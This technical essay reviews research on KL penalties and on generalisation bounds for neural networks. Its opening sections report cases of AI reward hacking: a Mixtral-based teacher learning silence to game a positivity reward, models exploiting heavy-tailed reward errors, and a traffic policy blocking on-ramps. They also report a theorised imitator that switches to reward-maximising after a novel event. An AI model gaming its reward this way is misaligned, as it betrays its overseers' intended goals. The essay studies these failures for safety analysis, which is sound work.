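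Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is severe for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might explain people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each program, there is a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant has at least about a millionth of the original's weight, so a trained model can make the switch with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. Continuing the new behaviour adds no further divergence, however long it lasts. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, which happens extremely slowly.

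No real network is this kind of imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained a model to play a teacher in a chat, with the original Mixtral as the student. The teacher model earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They designed it so that its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per chat.

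With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and shorter turns let more of them fit in a chat. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which the original Mixtral was also likely to output nothing. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the chats, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

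The behaviour got worse even though the KL limit held throughout. Lengthening the chats without raising the KL budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less common. A small divergence per token is therefore little reassurance when responses are long. The harm was mild, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only parts of their theory. For instance, silence was a simple behaviour, but its simplicity did not come from maximising the reward.

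They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data would give it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, a model close to this imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Even a perfect one would rule out only what those people would never do. If they make a mistake once in a million times, the table of KL limits still applies, and a limit of 10 nats would allow the model to make that mistake up to 76% of the time.

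### Errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

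Suppose the reference model's responses have errors in measured reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. Another model could produce such errors once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Its average measured reward would rise by at least 10 without any change in the typical quality of its responses, and its KL divergence from the reference would be only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of errors above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, producing errors above a million at the same rate would result in a divergence of about 10 nats.

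Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, a KL penalty works well, and loosening it lets the true value rise without limit. They doubt that errors are unrelated to true value in practice.

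Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for these two models, and a bounded reward would rule it out. But this reassurance comes from measuring the reward models. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

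### What KL penalties achieve in practice

The best reply to all this is that KL penalties do reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies on flawed rewards in five environments and then scored them on the true reward. They compared training without a penalty, training with the usual KL penalty on the policy's choice of actions, and training with a penalty based on a different measure, the chi-squared divergence. Higher scores are better:

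| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its reference. In traffic control, where the flawed reward was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The KL penalty prevented a collapse in all five tasks, although it brought little or no improvement over the reference in pandemic response and insulin dosing.

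Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm, so chi-squared gives large ratios much more weight. For best-of-1,000 sampling, it is at most about 499, which would limit the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 2.2%, between the 48% from KL divergence and the 0.1% from the ratio limit. Except for the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty in the table compares how often the policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. This matters for insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

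Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the flawed and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If $r$ is 0.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, any measured gain above 0.44 guarantees that the true reward has improved. The largest measured gain possible at that divergence is 1, so the bound can give a meaningful guarantee, unlike the second DPPO bound. Its main assumption is the value of the correlation $r$, which developers could estimate by having people rate a sample of the reference model's behaviour.

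Both the theorem and the experiments concern average reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which developers can't do when the true reward is unknown. In the chatbot task, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

The clinics could reasonably cite these results as a reason to use a KL penalty, but not as evidence of how often replies are dangerous. The average score would be almost the same whether one reply in a million was dangerous or one in 10,000.

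## How did generalisation bounds for neural networks stop being vacuous?

Generalisation bounds for large neural networks stopped being vacuous in 2017, when researchers began basing them on how far training had moved a model from a fixed starting point rather than on everything its architecture could represent. By 2026 the best of these bounds were within about ten percentage points of measured accuracy. But most of them apply to a randomised or heavily compressed version of a model, which is rarely the version people deploy.

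### Charging for every possible model

The simplest generalisation bound starts with a model that nobody has fitted to the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how misleading a test of such a model can be. On $n$ independent examples, the measured error rate falls short of the true one by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For the clinics' 30,000 messages, this gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. (Their clean run supports a much tighter limit of 0.01%, because Hoeffding's inequality takes no advantage of an error rate near zero.)

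Training breaks this argument, because it picks a model that does well on these particular examples. The remedy is to make the statement hold for every model that training could have picked. With $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them gets a misleading result is at most $N$ times the chance for a single model. This step is called the union bound. Setting $N e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to $\delta$, the allowed chance of error, and solving for $t$ gives a limit on the true error $R$ in terms of the measured error $\hat R$:

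$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all the candidates at once, which makes it a uniform convergence bound. The bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so if the clinics chose the best of a million models, their margin would rise only from 0.7 to 1.7 points.

A network with seven billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, so the number of possible models, $N$, is $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and $\ln N$ is about 78 billion. With a million examples, the theorem would limit the error rate to about 19,700%, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. To bring the margin down to 10 percentage points, developers would need about $4 \times 10^{12}$ independent examples. The trillions of tokens used to train some language models do not meet this requirement, because neighbouring tokens are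 not independent.

If the parameters can take any real value, $N$ is infinite, and theorists replace $\log N$ with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points on a page into any two groups if the points are not in a row, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is three. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least the number of parameters, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, so the bound is vacuous until the examples outnumber the parameters. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and a fully connected network with only 72 units in its first layer has more parameters than there are training images.

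### The random-label experiment

A network's capacity to memorise its training data turned out to be real as well as theoretical. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label on every training image with a random one and trained standard image classifiers on the result. There was nothing to learn, but the networks fitted the labels anyway. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

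| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The architecture and training settings were the same both times. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. The CIFAR-10 networks could even fit images of pure noise.

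This rules out explanations based on many classical bounds. Their penalty depends on the network, the training method and the number of examples, but not on the labels, so it is the same in both rows of the table. In the second row, the true error is 90 percentage points above the training error, so the penalty must be at least 90 points for the theorem to hold. The same penalty applies in the first row, where the real gap was only 14 points. Zhang and colleagues name three measures with this problem: VC dimension, Rademacher complexity (how well a class of models can fit random labels) and uniform stability (how much the trained model can change when one example does). A bound based on any of them is no evidence that a network has learned something, because a network that memorised noise gets the same bound.

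*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account can't be defended by saying that training only ever reaches a much smaller class of simple networks. A small class could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have been high. Explicit regularisation, meaning extra measures against overfitting, doesn't explain the generalisation either, because adding it raised the first network's accuracy on new images only from 86% to 89%.

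### Charging by description length

A useful bound has to give different penalties to networks with the same architecture, depending on what they learned. The union bound allows this, because nothing forces it to treat all candidates alike. Before seeing the data, a theorist can divide the allowed chance of error unequally, giving each model $h$ a share $P(h)\,\delta$, as long as the numbers $P(h)$ add up to at most 1. The same derivation then gives each model its own penalty:

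$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$P$ is called the prior, and it must be fixed without using the training examples. A bad prior makes the bound loose but leaves it valid.

Any file format provides a prior. If a program can rebuild the model from a file of $C$ bits, the theorist sets $P(h) = 2^{-C}$. These numbers add up to at most 1 if no valid file is the beginning of another one. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $C \ln 2$, and the calculation is simple:

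1. Choose a file format before looking at the data.
2. Train a model by any method and compress it into that format.
3. Measure the compressed model's error on the training examples.
4. Multiply the file's length in bits by 0.69, divide by twice the number of examples, take the square root, and add the result to the measured error.

With a million examples, a file of 100,000 bits adds 19 percentage points to the error bound, and one of 10,000 bits adds 6. The term for confidence is too small to matter here. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. Memorising random labels requires a large file, because the file has to store them in some form.

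PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single model to a distribution $Q$ over models, such as a network whose weights contain random noise. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes the KL divergence of $Q$ from the prior. This divergence can be smaller for a network that works well across a wide range of weights than for one that needs exact weights.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

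Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained a network in the usual way and then added random noise to every weight, adjusting both the weights and the amount of noise to make the bound as small as possible. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights. The table shows the results for a network of about 470,000 parameters with true labels and with random ones.

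| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error, original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Measured error, noisy network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| Upper estimate of VC dimension | 26 million | 26 million |
| KL divergence from the prior | 5,144 nats | 201,131 nats |
| PAC-Bayes bound, noisy network | 16.1% | 135% |

The VC dimension is the same in both columns, while the KL divergence is 39 times larger for the network that memorised noise. The 16.1% bound is low partly because it comes from a version of the theorem that is tighter when errors are rare. The square-root formula would have given about 24%.

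The 16.1% bound applies to a network that draws new random weights each time it classifies an image. Developers have little reason to deploy such a network, since the original makes about half as many mistakes. The theorem does not bound the original network's error, even though its weights are close to the centre of the distribution from which the random weights are drawn.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied the file-length recipe to ImageNet. They used standard compression methods, which set most of a network's weights to zero and round the others to a few shared values. They also subtracted some bits because the network tolerates small errors in its weights. The resulting bound on the error rate was 96.5%, which was only just non-vacuous, since guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error rate of 99.9%. ResNet-50,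 a popular network of the time, misclassifies about 24% of new images.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues lowered the ImageNet bound to 94.1% in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). On MNIST with all ten digits, they lowered the best compression bound from 46% to 11.55%. They did this by compressing the classifiers further, from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes for MNIST and from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes for ImageNet.

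Compressing the model this much damages it. By the formula above, a 46.3-kilobyte file adds about 32 percentage points to the ImageNet bound, which suggests that at least 60 of the bound's 94.1 points came from errors on the training images. Companies often deploy compressed networks, but they don't deploy ones that misclassify most of their training images.

### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further difficulties. Developers usually score them by the number of bits needed to encode the next token, which has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded quantities. Their training examples are also documents, and the tokens within a document are not independent because each depends on the ones before it.

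Lotfi and colleagues dealt with both in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing, which makes the score finite, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. To keep the file short, they left most of the network at its random starting values and trained only a small, highly constrained update. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, also from 2024, counts tokens instead of documents. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a much larger file can incur the same penalty. However, the resulting claim is narrower, because it covers how well the model predicts the next token after the contexts in its training data, not how well it predicts a new document.

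These bounds reached models as large as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the bounds still cover only modified versions of the networks. How much this matters depends on the modification. The early constrained models wrote such poor text that nobody would deploy them, but some later ones were ordinary models stored at lower precision, which people do use.

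Finzi and colleagues then studied how such bounds change with model size in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). If developers increase the parameters and the training tokens in proportion, the file length per token stays roughly constant. A larger model's score also varies less from token to token, and rounding its weights does less damage, so the guaranteed limit on the gap between its scores on training text and new text shrinks.

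### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In July 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applied these methods to a kind of training that developers use to improve reasoning. In this training, a program checks each answer, for example by running a model's code against tests, and rewards the correct ones. The paper bounds the accuracy of models trained this way from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It counts only the update that training makes to the base model towards the file's size. The base model adds nothing to that size because it was fixed in advance and can be part of the program that reads the file.

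Suppose there are $n$ training prompts, the model answers each of them $k$ times, and the update takes up $C$ bits. If rewards are 0 or 1, their Theorem 1 guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The $2\ln C$ term accounts for recording the length of the file. The bracket is new, and is needed because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem once and fail at it the next time. The measured accuracy therefore depends on chance in both the choice of prompts and the model's answers. The 1 in the bracket accounts for the prompts, and the $1/\sqrt{k}$ accounts for the answers.

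The union bound needs this luck to be independent of the model, but the probability of each answer depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues solve this by imagining that all the random numbers are drawn beforehand. To choose a token, they add one of these numbers to the model's score for each candidate and take the candidate with the highest total. If the numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. The prompt, the random numbers and the model then determine the answer, so the original proof works with each prompt and its numbers as one example.

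A standard update is far too large for this bound, so they shrink it in three stages:

1. They train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. Only 16 numbers can change in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total.
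3. They round each of these numbers to one of five values and compress the result.

The final update takes up less than a kilobyte. The teacher can be as complicated as necessary, because the theorem's penalty depends only on the size of the final file. Training the small update directly, without the teacher, gave bounds that were 15% lower on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same base model gave vacuous bounds, even in its smallest form.

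To save computing time, they measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts with 64 answers per prompt, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column below shows the total penalty from their formulas at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Size of update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
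| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

This matches the paper's main result, that the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the guarantee shows that training improved accuracy on new prompts. The database task has the smallest penalty despite having the largest update, because it has five times as many prompts as the others. A separate calculation for that task used the training reward, which is 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that a program can't read. The base model averaged 0.04 and the student 0.64, and the guaranteed average was 0.56.

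The guarantee covers the student after rounding. Unlike the noisy digit classifier, this model is one somebody could sensibly deploy, and Zhu and colleagues hope that developers will certify specialised models this way before using them. But the student keeps only 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance, so a developer who mainly wants accuracy would deploy the teacher, which has no useful bound. Zhu and colleagues also point out that many models in use are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and nobody has shown that such small updates work at that scale.

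The theorem's premises also need checking. One is that the prompts in use come from the same source as the training prompts. If they don't, the paper's remedy is to test the model on labelled examples from the new source. Another is that the base model is independent of the training prompts, since otherwise it can't be part of a prior. Many of the prompts come from public datasets that were online for years before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If its developers trained it on some of those problems, the measured accuracy partly reflects memorisation that the bound doesn't account for, and the guaranteed accuracy could be too high.

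### Attempts to certify unmodified models

Since 2025 several groups have tried to bound the error of a model exactly as its developers trained it. Than and Phan calculated bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and calculates a penalty from the number of training images in each. The bounds range from 30%, for a network with a measured error of 20%, to 56%.

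The theorem behind these results can't be correct as stated. Its penalty doesn't depend on the model, and with the paper's simplest choice of regions it is 36.65 percentage points for every network on the list. The same penalty would also apply to the ImageNet network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, which had a training error of 4.8%. The theorem would therefore limit that network's error on new images to about 41%, but the true figure is 99.9%. The mistake seems to be a step in the proof that treats the trained model as independent of its training images. A safety case should not use these bounds unless someone repairs the proof.

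In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) leave the weights of two language models unchanged and attach a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The complexity penalty in their bound depends on the choice of features, not the number of weights. They evaluated the bound on 70,000 held-out sequences. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.4 bits per token and the bound was 14.8, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 6.4, 13.6 and 18.0.

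They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the held-out text would give a tighter limit. For GPT-2, the penalty would be less than 0.1 bits instead of about 7. To keep the score finite, they also certify an equal mix of the model's predictions and uniform guessing, rather than the model's predictions alone. Nobody would deploy this mix as a language model, because it picks a random token half the time.

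Another approach is to treat the model as fixed and certify only the prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's commercial model, when it was used to detect hate speech. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, so short, natural prompts add less to the bound. Using at most 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a measured error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. A longer prompt, which they had optimised only for accuracy, had a bound of 163%. A company could deploy the certified model and prompt unchanged. But the answer is always yes or no, so the 46.8% bound is only slightly better than the 50% error expected from a coin toss.

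The most promising method proves a bound for a simpler model and then measures how much that model differs from the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a surrogate that is simple enough to certify, then count how often it and the original give different answers on held-out examples. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 20% of new inputs and the two models disagree on at most 15%, the original is wrong on at most 35%. The examples used to count disagreements don't need labels, which makes them easier to collect. The table shows the bounds for two ordinary image classifiers at 99% confidence or slightly less.

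| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the original | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Bound, surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Bound, compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Bound, randomised surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Older bound based on the size of the weights | 314 million % | $4 \times 10^{21}$ % |

These bounds apply to the networks that a developer would use, but they require keeping some data out of training. The best of them relies little on generalisation theory, because the guarantee for the first surrogate comes from testing it on the examples outside its subset. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 is similar. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half the data, then fitted an update of about 30 bytes to the other half, which barely improved the network, if at all.

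Counting disagreements is useful even without a generalisation bound. Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models to classify Amazon reviews and compared each with a version stored at 4 bits per weight. For both models, they could guarantee that the error rate changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. If the clinics' supplier compresses the model after the test, the clinics could run both versions on 30,000 new messages, without asking doctors for the right answers. If the two versions agree on every message, they disagree on at most 0.01% of future ones. Adding this to the original model's error bound shows that the compressed model misfiles at most 0.02%. The test and the comparison each have 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%.

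## Does a non-vacuous bound explain or predict anything?

A non-vacuous bound limits a model's error, but a model with a lower bound than another can still have a higher error. The bound also may not explain why the model works. In large experiments, no bound or similar measure has reliably predicted how a change in training will affect a network's error on new data. Researchers still disagree about whether the tightest bounds explain anything.

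### Tightness, ranking and explanation

People want three different things from a generalisation bound. A tight bound is close to the true error. A bound that ranks well is usually lower for the better of two models. A bound that explains generalisation identifies what keeps the error low, so that people can predict the effects of a change.

A bound can do one of these without the others. Suppose the clinics are choosing between two models and have two valid bounds for each:

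| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 2% | 4% |
| Tighter bound | 9% | 7% |
| Vacuous bound | 300% | 500% |

If the clinics went by the tighter bound, they would choose the worse model. The vacuous bound would lead them to the better one.

A held-out test usually gives an accurate number and a good ranking but no explanation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls such a test "essentially silent" as a theory, because its result depends on every detail of one network and one source of data. VC dimension, by contrast, depends on very few details, but it wrongly predicts what happens when developers make a network wider or deeper.

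A bound could match the true error in every experiment without explaining it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. One valid bound on its error is proportional to the size of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged but makes the bound ten times as high. Shrinking the weights enough can bring the formula's result below the true error, because the training examples no longer clear the margin that the theorem requires. The size of the weights is a side effect of training on that data, and changing it doesn't affect the error.

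### Bounds that rise while the error falls

More training data normally lowers a network's error on new data, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found bounds that rise instead. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST digits. With $m$ training examples, the test error fell roughly as $1/m^{0.43}$, while two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by nearly two-thirds and make the bounds almost five times higher. The formulas divide by $\sqrt{m}$, but the weights grow and move further from their starting values as data is added, which more than offsets the division. The problem was worst when the networks updated their weights after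 every few examples, and less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds, which requires one statement to hold for every candidate model at once. The usual way to tighten such a bound is to leave out models that training would never choose. They left out as many as possible, keeping only the models that training produces. They then constructed a case where all those models are nearly perfect and the best possible uniform convergence bound is still close to 100%.

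In their example, each input has a short part that contains the signal and a much longer part that is random noise. The classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, and its answer is the sign of the total. Its weights start at zero and it takes one training step. For inputs whose correct answer is positive, the totals are approximately as follows:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise in the training examples. The answer is correct.
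- On a training input, the noise contributes another 32, because the weights contain a copy of that same noise. The total is 36, and the answer is correct.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is 4 − 32, or −28, and the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a dataset on which the classifier is always wrong. This dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, since the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound at 95% confidence can fail on 5% of possible datasets, but that 5% must be the same for every model, and each model has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between measured and true error.

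The same thing happened with a real network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although it made few mistakes on ordinary new points.

One objection is that learning theorists have proved uniform convergence to be necessary for a classification problem to be learnable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) answers that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one particular algorithm does well on one particular source of data. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves note that their result might not hold for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. They also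 note that it covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the measured error can be from the true error in either direction. A purely one-sided bound might avoid the problem, but they know of no easy way to get one, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples too.

The non-vacuous bounds from the previous section are consistent with this, because most of them apply to modified networks. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this bound would not fully explain why the original classifier works, and prove that it cannot be extended to the original. They suspect that compression and added randomness produce good bounds for real networks by removing similar clutter.

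One suggested alternative is algorithmic stability, which measures the effect of replacing one training example. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) takes this approach for networks that fit their data with the smallest possible weights. But *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that the strictest form of stability, which covers every possible dataset, is usually intractable to compute for deep networks. It proposes certifying quantities from one particular sample instead.

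### Large comparisons of measures

Experimenters can test directly whether a bound ranks networks correctly by training many networks and checking whether those with lower bounds generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000. They calculated over 40 measures, many taken from bounds, and compared each with the gap between training and test error.

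The table shows the rank correlation for some of the measures. A score of 1 means the measure put every pair of networks in the right order, and −1 means it put every pair in the wrong order.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sharpness (how easily small changes to the weights damage training accuracy) | 0.484 |
| Path norm (the size of the weights along all paths through the network) | 0.373 |
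| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| A bound based on the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 |

Sharpness ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly, and the spectral bound about 23%. Always picking the network with the worse spectral bound would have been right about 77% of the time, more often than using any other measure in the table. So the spectral bound carries information about generalisation, but in the opposite direction from what its theory suggests.

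A good overall score can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that depends only on a network's depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.362, higher than the PAC-Bayes bound. They therefore also averaged the scores over comparisons in which only one setting changed. On this average, the depth measure scored 0.11, the PAC-Bayes bound 0.360 and sharpness 0.516.

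Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages still hide failures. They think a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction, so they looked for each measure's worst result. They tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Every measure had at least one change for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. One measure derived from PAC-Bayes theory did well when networks went from three layers to four, but failed completely when they went from four to five. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some bounds based on the size of the weights grew as data was added, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found.

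This is a demanding test, and Dziugaite and colleagues don't expect any theory to survive every possible change. Some measures predicted the right direction for a large share of the changes. The effect of width was also hard to predict, partly because changing width rarely made a difference larger than random variation (328 of 4,000 comparisons). A measure that fails in some cases could still be useful in others, but a developer would have to know where it fails.

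### Why no bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that some of the looseness is unavoidable, rather than a fault of the particular bounds. Its first result covers bounds that depend only on the training set, the trained model and the class of models it came from. No such bound can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data source if the models are overparameterised, meaning roughly that they can fit the training data in many different ways.

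Suppose there are only 2,000 possible messages, all equally common, and the right queue for each one is arbitrary. A model trains on 1,000 of them and sorts those perfectly. If it happens to have learned the true rule, its error is zero. If it is only guessing on the rest, its error is about 25%. The training messages and the model look the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the guessing model, so it is loose for the perfect one.

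Gastpar and colleagues prove that when the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, the estimate is off by about this much or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source they consider.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only to a limited extent. An algorithm that learns one family of rules from very few examples must be strongly biased toward that family. If the true rule belongs to a different family but matches one from the first family on the training examples, the algorithm will still choose a rule from the first family and be wrong on new inputs. The training data can look the same in both cases. Gastpar and colleagues therefore find a trade-off between learning well and having a bound that is tight for every source of data. In one task with 11 possible answers, any estimate of the error is off by about 45 percentage points more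 than 40% of the time.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state one of two extra assumptions. One is a restriction on the data, such as a list of natural sources for which the bound is tight. The other is a property of the training algorithm that prevents it from learning the families of rules that cause the problem. The theorem does not apply to held-out tests because they use extra data.

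The theorem still allows a bound to be tight for a particular model. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge the view that uniform tightness doesn't matter, since anyone can calculate a bound for their own network and see whether it is good enough. That view seems right for a safety case, because the clinics need a low limit only for the model they will use.

### Do the tightest bounds explain generalisation?

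*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is a prominent defence of the idea that existing theory can account for deep learning. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland cite it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) for what they call "soft-preference" techniques, which allow any model but favour some, such as those with short descriptions. The PAC-Bayes and compression bounds quantify this preference.

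The best evidence for this view is that these bounds can separate learning from memorising, as in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with random labels. Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022 and argued that their compression bounds were tight enough to explain generalisation.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute this. They recalculated the compression bounds for different amounts of training data. The compressed network made many errors on its training examples, and its training error rose with more data until it was close to the test error. The KL divergence, which is supposed to measure complexity, barely changed. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it measures how much compression damages the network.

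The point about training errors is strong. An ordinary network gets almost all its training examples right, so a bound made up mostly of the compressed network's mistakes doesn't explain why the ordinary network does well. The flat KL divergence is less damaging. If a network learns the same rule from more examples, its description should stay the same length, and the penalty still shrinks because the formula divides by the number of examples.

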